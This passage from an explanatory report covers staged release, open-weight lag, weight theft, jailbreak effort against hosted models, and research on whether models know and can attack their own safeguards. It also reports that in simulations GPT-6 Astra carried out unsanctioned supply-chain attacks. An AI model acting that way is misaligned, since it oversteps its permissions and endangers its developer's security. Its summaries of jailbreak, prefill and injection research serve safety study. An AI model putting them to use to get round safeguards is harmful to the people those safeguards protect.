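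A provider can also withdraw a model after launch, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

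Nobody could have withdrawn a model with published weights in this way, because the copies would have kept working. But the developer's power to stop misuse also makes a hosted model less dependable. For more than two weeks, the suspension cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. UK AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that no provider can change or retire a model that someone depends on.

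Staged release stops people who are not on the access list and cannot get help from someone who is. It is temporary by design, so its value depends on how much defenders repair before others get similar abilities, either by breaking the guarded model or by downloading an unguarded one.

### How long hosted models resist experts

Query attacks still succeed against the best hosted models. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

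However, the effort needed to break safeguards has increased for some models. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw. The second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Seven hours of work may therefore be enough to stop a casual attacker, but an expert with a serious purpose could complete it in about one working day.

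The protection is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. These times come from different models and types of misuse, so they do not establish a steady trend.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 6.7%. Most single attempts would fail, but an attacker who can keep trying without being banned would probably succeed.

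Withholding weights makes strong safeguards possible, but the developer still has to build them. UK AISI describes open-weight models as "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse", and Davies reports that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But UK AISI also found that the safeguards on some hosted models, and those for some subjects on otherwise well-defended models, were broken about as quickly as those on open-weight models.

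More capable models are not automatically better protected either. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into developing and testing them.

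### The lag of open models

A safeguard on a hosted model loses much of its purpose once people can download an equally capable model without one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index to when the open model's weights became public. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

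Other groups have made similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. CAISI compared the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier American models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some of them private.

| Source | Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Broad index | 3 months on average |
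| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking tests | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
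| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some of the shorter estimates are too optimistic about open models. When a test's questions are public, developers can prepare for it, which raises scores more than ability. UK AISI's hacking results are more relevant to safeguards than a general index, but they cover only a few open models.

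The lag at release also differs from how long an ability stays out of reach of open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. Fable 5 had launched 148 days before that release and scored lower than Fable 5.1, so its lead over open models on this index lasted at most 148 days. An ability that first appears in a closed model soon after a strong open release may not reach open models until the next strong release.

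Open-weight models seem to take longer to catch up with closed models in hacking than in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they choose. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

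By October, an open-weight model could do some of the work that Anthropic tries to block. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look. Still, an attacker who wants this help no longer needs to jailbreak Fable 5, whose classifiers are supposed to stop it from writing such attacks.

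Open models can also be cheaper. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks takes into account whether other tools already offer the same ability. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software, would have been serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects it. Protecting a particular ability similarly matters less as other models acquire it.

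Withholding weights still offers some protection, because it is partly responsible for the lag. If the leading developers published each model's weights at launch, there would be no lag. As long as closed models keep improving, their newest abilities remain out of reach for some months. UK AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair systems and governments can prepare. The delay protects against attackers who need the strongest available model immediately, but does little to stop those who can wait.

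### Stealing the weights

Withholding weights works only if the developer can keep them secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's security, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and compromised suppliers. It also defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that reaching the highest level would take years and probably government help.

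Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers and ignore later fixes, bans and access rules. Few attackers could steal them, but those who could are among the most dangerous. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are also the most likely to be able to steal it.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because large files take longer to copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take more than three days. A developer could notice the transfer in that time, unless the thief also controlled the monitoring system or could carry away a disk.

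AI agents may also threaten the security of model weights. A September 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or equipment the target trusts, are one of the routes in RAND's list. Developers may therefore need to protect weights from their own agents as well as human intruders.

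### Copying abilities through outputs

A company can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights by distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's answers. Papernot and colleagues used a similar method to build a surrogate image classifier, but distillation aims to produce a useful model. The new model does not inherit the provider's external classifiers, and it refuses requests only if its own training teaches it to. If its developer publishes the weights, people who could not have copied the original model themselves can download the new one.

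Distillation may copy hacking skills less well than other abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason for K3's weak results on the hardest tests. It may be because hosted classifiers block answers that would teach a copy those skills. If so, the safeguards on a hosted model also limit what its competitors can copy, although nobody has tested this directly.

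### What secrecy costs

Keeping weights private also keeps them from people who want to test safeguards. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model cannot use the strongest attacks, examine its internal workings or fine-tune it. These auditors can therefore miss weaknesses that an attacker with stolen weights would find.

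Open release let Pandya and colleagues run models defended with SecAlign and show that the defence was weaker than its developers had reported. UK AISI also does some of its own safety research on open-weight models. Other users benefit because they can adapt a model to their work and run it privately, without sending data to its developer.

Defenders of secrecy reply that a company can give auditors deep access without publishing anything. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their external safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability, while the public versions kept their safeguards. UK AISI also attacked the monitors that leading companies use internally that year, which ordinary customers cannot reach.

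Such arrangements answer much of the objection, but they depend on the company's cooperation. The company chooses the auditors, the length of the test and often what the auditors can examine. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often still can only send queries and see outputs. The Decoder reported that even a government institute did not get to check the final repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards. If the defence had been published, any researcher could have repeated the test.

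A company can reduce this drawback by publishing the design of its safeguards while keeping the weights private. Anthropic has published a list of the hacking requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow, and outsiders can compare it with the model's behaviour. But they can test the model only through queries, so they may still miss failures that a search with gradients would find.

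## Whether a model knows its own safeguards better than outsiders do

A model's access to its own safeguards can mean five different things, and a model can have some of them without the others. When a model's weights are secret, attackers and most auditors cannot see them, but the model runs on them every time it answers. This does not by itself show that the model has better access to its safeguards than any outsider.

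| What the model has | What it gets from this | Who else can get the same |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on certain weights | Its behaviour, but no list of the weights | Every copy of the model |
| It can read the weights | Every parameter, and gradients if it has the hardware to compute them | Anyone with the file |
| It can report on its internal states | Some information about its current activations | Anyone who can read the activations |
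| It has read documents about itself | Whatever the documents contain | Anyone who has read them |
| It can query copies of itself | The copies' replies | Any customer |

Running on a set of weights does not tell a model what those weights are. Each layer combines its weights with the activations it receives and passes on only the result. The toy detector with the score s = 3x₁ − x₂ returns 1 for the input (2, 5), but that output does not reveal that its weights are 3 and −1. An outsider can find them as well as the detector could, by opening the file or by querying the detector with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

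A model running normally has no access to its gradients either. Computing them requires a loss, which needs a target answer, and nobody sets one when a customer asks a question. The software would also have to store every layer's activations and work back through them, which ordinary chat services have no reason to do. Training software does compute gradients, but it sends them to the program that updates the weights, and the model never receives them as input. The gradients affect the trained weights, but the weights don't record the gradients' values.

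A model can learn a lot about its safeguards from documents and from copies of itself. A model whose training text included the papers on Constitutional Classifiers may be able to explain how they work, and an agent with a customer account can send test prompts to another copy of itself. But an attacker can read the same papers and open the same kind of account. A model could have an advantage over a well-informed customer only through reports on its own internal states, because its activations influence what it writes.

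### Testing for privileged self-knowledge

Privileged self-knowledge is knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks. To test for it, researchers give two models the same examples of the first model's behaviour and ask both the same questions about what the first model would do. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it has probably used information that the examples don't contain.

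*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation. For example, someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during their sleep and correctly concludes that they have a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Likewise, a model that sends itself a prompt and studies the reply is not introspecting.

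Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the best-known test. They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Asking for a property kept the models from just answering the prompt, and the models could not write out any reasoning first. Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, fine-tuned a different model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

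Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being better at the task in general. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

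In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the team changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although the team had not trained it to predict the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally how its answer would begin and then identifying the property it was asked to predict.

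The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting how long a reply would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name a story's main character. Self-simulation would also explain these failures, since a model might work out a single word internally but not a whole story.

The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way to a user. Llama correctly predicted whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. This failure is more relevant to safeguards than the success with second characters, because an attacker wants to know what kind of pressure will change a model's answer.

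### Is the advantage only similarity?

A model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For each pair of sentences, they measured which one a model preferred:

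Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged self-knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own Δ more closely than the Δ of a near-identical model. The team found no such effect for grammar or next-word prediction. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and measured grammatical preferences never exceeded 0.25. The team did not fine-tune the models, so the results don't rule out that training could produce self-knowledge, as it seems to have done in Binder and colleagues' experiments.

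Song, Lederman and colleagues also found no sign that models know themselves better than outsiders do. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same text. In principle, each model had information the others lacked, because it could compare the words drawn with the probabilities it had computed for them.

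*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. The models were fine-tuned to explain what a model's internal features represent, and how its output changes when someone alters its activations or removes part of its input. Explanations of features were also more accurate the more similar the explaining model was to the model it explained. A closely related model may therefore have much of the same advantage, and an attacker may be able to download one.

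The question was still open in late 2026. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a system for interpreting a model's activations usually works better when researchers build it from that model rather than another. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their internal signals, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training. It suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the original's answers, as Binder and colleagues did.

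### Detecting concepts placed in activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations at one layer while asking whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought and identified the concept before the word had appeared in the reply.

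Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected injected concepts about 20% of the time when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it ramble about the concept or write garbled text. In one trial where the concept was "ocean", it said it noticed nothing but also mentioned that the ocean remained calm.

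Someone who sees only the conversation could not identify the injected concept, because it appears nowhere in the prompt. An attacker with white-box access could do better than 20% by reading the activations directly. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that the model has an advantage over customers, not over an attacker who has the weights.

Later work questions what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could often tell injections from normal trials, but they also labelled many of these prompts as injections. They still failed to separate injections from manipulated prompts when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, so they may notice only that something is unusual. *Emergent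 Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues also tested earlier claims that models can predict labels that researchers derived from the models' activations. In one task with three labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only two names from the prompt was right 50% of the time. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier was trained on far more examples than the 30 Llama was given. But it shows that much of the information needed to predict the labels was in the input, which outsiders can also see.

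Training greatly improves detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned with LoRA detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. But good detection doesn't prove that a model examines its own states. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever the activations become unusually large. Such a rule might still be good enough for a safeguard.

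Another of Lindsey's experiments used a known attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a model's reply. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident, but accepted it as its own if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. A model might therefore sometimes recognise that it did not write an opening. But an attacker who holds the weights can make the same injection, so this ability would be a weak defence for an open-weight model.

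### Predicting refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, ranged from safe questions to clearly harmful ones.

| Model | All requests | Refused 20–40% of the time | Refused 60–80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
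| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The models predicted well overall whether they would refuse a request, but did much worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which are the ones an attacker would try first. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 60% to 80% of these requests, so the models' predictions added little. Llama's low overall score came mainly from predicting that it would refuse requests it then answered. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

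None of this shows that models know their own safeguards better than outsiders do, because Gondil did not ask any other model to predict the same refusals. A rough calculation suggests that an outsider could do well. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level, which contains a third of all requests, and 57% at the next level up, which contains a sixth. Suppose they answered everything below the middle level and refused everything at the top. An outsider who predicted refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest would then be right about 93% of the time, matching Sonnet 4's accuracy without any information about the particular model.

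Outside classifiers have been less accurate on less clear-cut requests. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained several to predict from the prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse, and the best was right 75.9% of the time. This figure can't be compared with Gondil's because the questions came from a different source and the model is long out of date.

Someone with the weights doesn't need to ask a model for a prediction. Arditi and colleagues' study of the refusal direction, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), estimates the chance of refusal from the probabilities of the first token in the reply:

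P(refusal) ≈ Σ p(t | prompt), summed over the tokens t that usually begin a refusal

For many models, the most important token that signals a refusal is "I". Estimating the chance of refusal from the probabilities of such tokens takes one run of the model, and a customer with score access could do much the same if the service returns those probabilities. A customer with text-only access can just send the request and see whether the model refuses, so a model's predictions of its own refusals would save that customer a few queries at most.

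A model also can't learn about a separate classifier through introspection, because the classifier's activations never enter the model. Even perfect introspection would reveal only the refusals that come from the model's own weights. The same limit applies to a probe that reads the model's activations, since the probe's weights are outside the model. If a customer asks Claude what Anthropic's classifiers will block, Claude can draw on documents, the conversation and general reasoning, all of which are available to other models too.

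### Does a model attack itself better?

A model with useful self-knowledge should be unusually good at attacking itself. In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) had each target model help produce the attack on itself. Across 11 models, this succeeded on an average of 94.7% of requests in one test set, compared with 91.7% for the best method that used a separate attacker model. The separate attacker did slightly better against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two methods differ in many ways, and the researchers did not test their own method with a different model helping in the target's place, so the three-point difference may have nothing to do with self-knowledge.

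A fair test needs several attackers and several targets in every combination. Let S(A→B) be the success rate of model A when it attacks model B. For two models, the advantage specific to self-attacks is

[S(A→A) − S(B→A)] − [S(A→B) − S(B→B)]

Suppose A succeeds against itself 30% of the time and against B 60% of the time, while B succeeds against A 20% of the time and against itself 50% of the time. A is the better attacker by 10 points against both targets, so its lead in attacks on itself is not a self-advantage, and the formula gives zero. If B instead succeeded against itself 65% of the time, the formula would give 15 points, and the two models together would have some advantage against themselves.

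All the attackers also need the same query budget, feedback and judge. An attack can fit a model closely just because the search queried it many times. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does not test any model that helped to create or tune its attacks, because that model would be at an unfair disadvantage.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, came close to the full design, with 22 attackers, 29 targets and more than 600 pairs. Attack success depended mainly on the gap in general ability between the two models. On the median curve across targets, the success rate p follows

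log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

where the gap is the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, after converting each score s to log(s / (1 − s)). A model attacking itself has a gap of about zero, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 31%. If models had useful knowledge of their own weaknesses, their attacks on themselves should succeed more often than their targets' curves predict. The main analysis doesn't single out these pairs, although the same kind of data could answer the question.

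Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, because models with safety training often decline to write attacks. As a result, even an attacker that began as the same model as the target differed from it in the safeguard under attack. If a model's self-predictions follow its changed behaviour, as Binder and colleagues found, an attacker without refusals might wrongly predict that the target would comply. A better test would use attackers that cooperate without any change to their weights.

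### The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini

In a published comparison, Hofer and colleagues ran TAP, a method in which a language model writes the attacks, once with GPT-5 as the attacker and once with GPT-5-mini, keeping everything else the same. The comparison can look like evidence that a model attacks itself best.

| Target and type of injection | GPT-5-mini attacks | GPT-5 attacks | Ratio | Difference |
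|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, universal | 0.4% | 4.7% | 11.8 | 4.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, universal | 10.7% | 45.2% | 4.2 | 34.5 points |
| GPT-5, single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.6 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% | 1.2 | 8.0 points |

For universal injections, switching the attacker to GPT-5 multiplied the success rate by 11.8 when GPT-5 was also the target and by only 4.2 when Qwen3-4B was the target. But the weaker attacker succeeded against GPT-5 in only 0.4% of trials, or about 8 of 1,920 (80 task pairs, four searches and six trials of each injection). If it had succeeded 8 more times, the ratio would have been about 6 instead of 11.8. In percentage points, switching to GPT-5 raised the success rate eight times as much against Qwen3-4B as against GPT-5.

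GPT-5-mini, the weaker attacker, also refused more often than GPT-5. Even after Hofer and colleagues reworded its instructions, about 23% of its unsuccessful searches ended in an empty injection or a refusal. Part of GPT-5's advantage therefore came from refusing less often. The rest probably reflects general ability, because GPT-5 is better at writing a universal injection, which has to work in many situations.

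GPT-5 against GPT-5 is the only self-attack among the four combinations of attacker and target. The experiment includes no attacks on GPT-5-mini and no attacker from another company that is as strong as GPT-5. GPT-5-mini is also a poor stand-in for an outsider, since OpenAI made both models and may have trained them similarly. Hofer and colleagues were measuring how much the attacker's ability matters. Their results support the conclusion that it matters, but do not show any advantage from self-knowledge.

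### A model with its own weights as a file

An agent could get ordinary white-box access to itself if someone gave it a file of its weights and a computer able to run them. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, that file is already public.

The agent could not learn much by reading the weights file as text. If it read a million of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, it would have seen less than a millionth of them. It would need the same software as a human researcher and enough hardware to run it. Just holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take about 20 of the 144-gigabyte processors that Hofer and colleagues used, and computing gradients would take more.

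The agent's access would come from the file and the computer, so any other model with the same file, tools and skill could run the same attacks. The agent might need a label, a document or a comparison of the file's behaviour with its own to tell which file held its weights. Changes to the copy would not affect the agent unless the agent or someone else replaced the weights it runs on.

An agent built on a closed model might instead download a closely related open model and use it as a surrogate. Attacks transfer better between related models, as GCG injections did within the Qwen family. But this would not give the agent an advantage over outsiders, because a human attacker or an unrelated model could download the same open model and prepare the same attacks.
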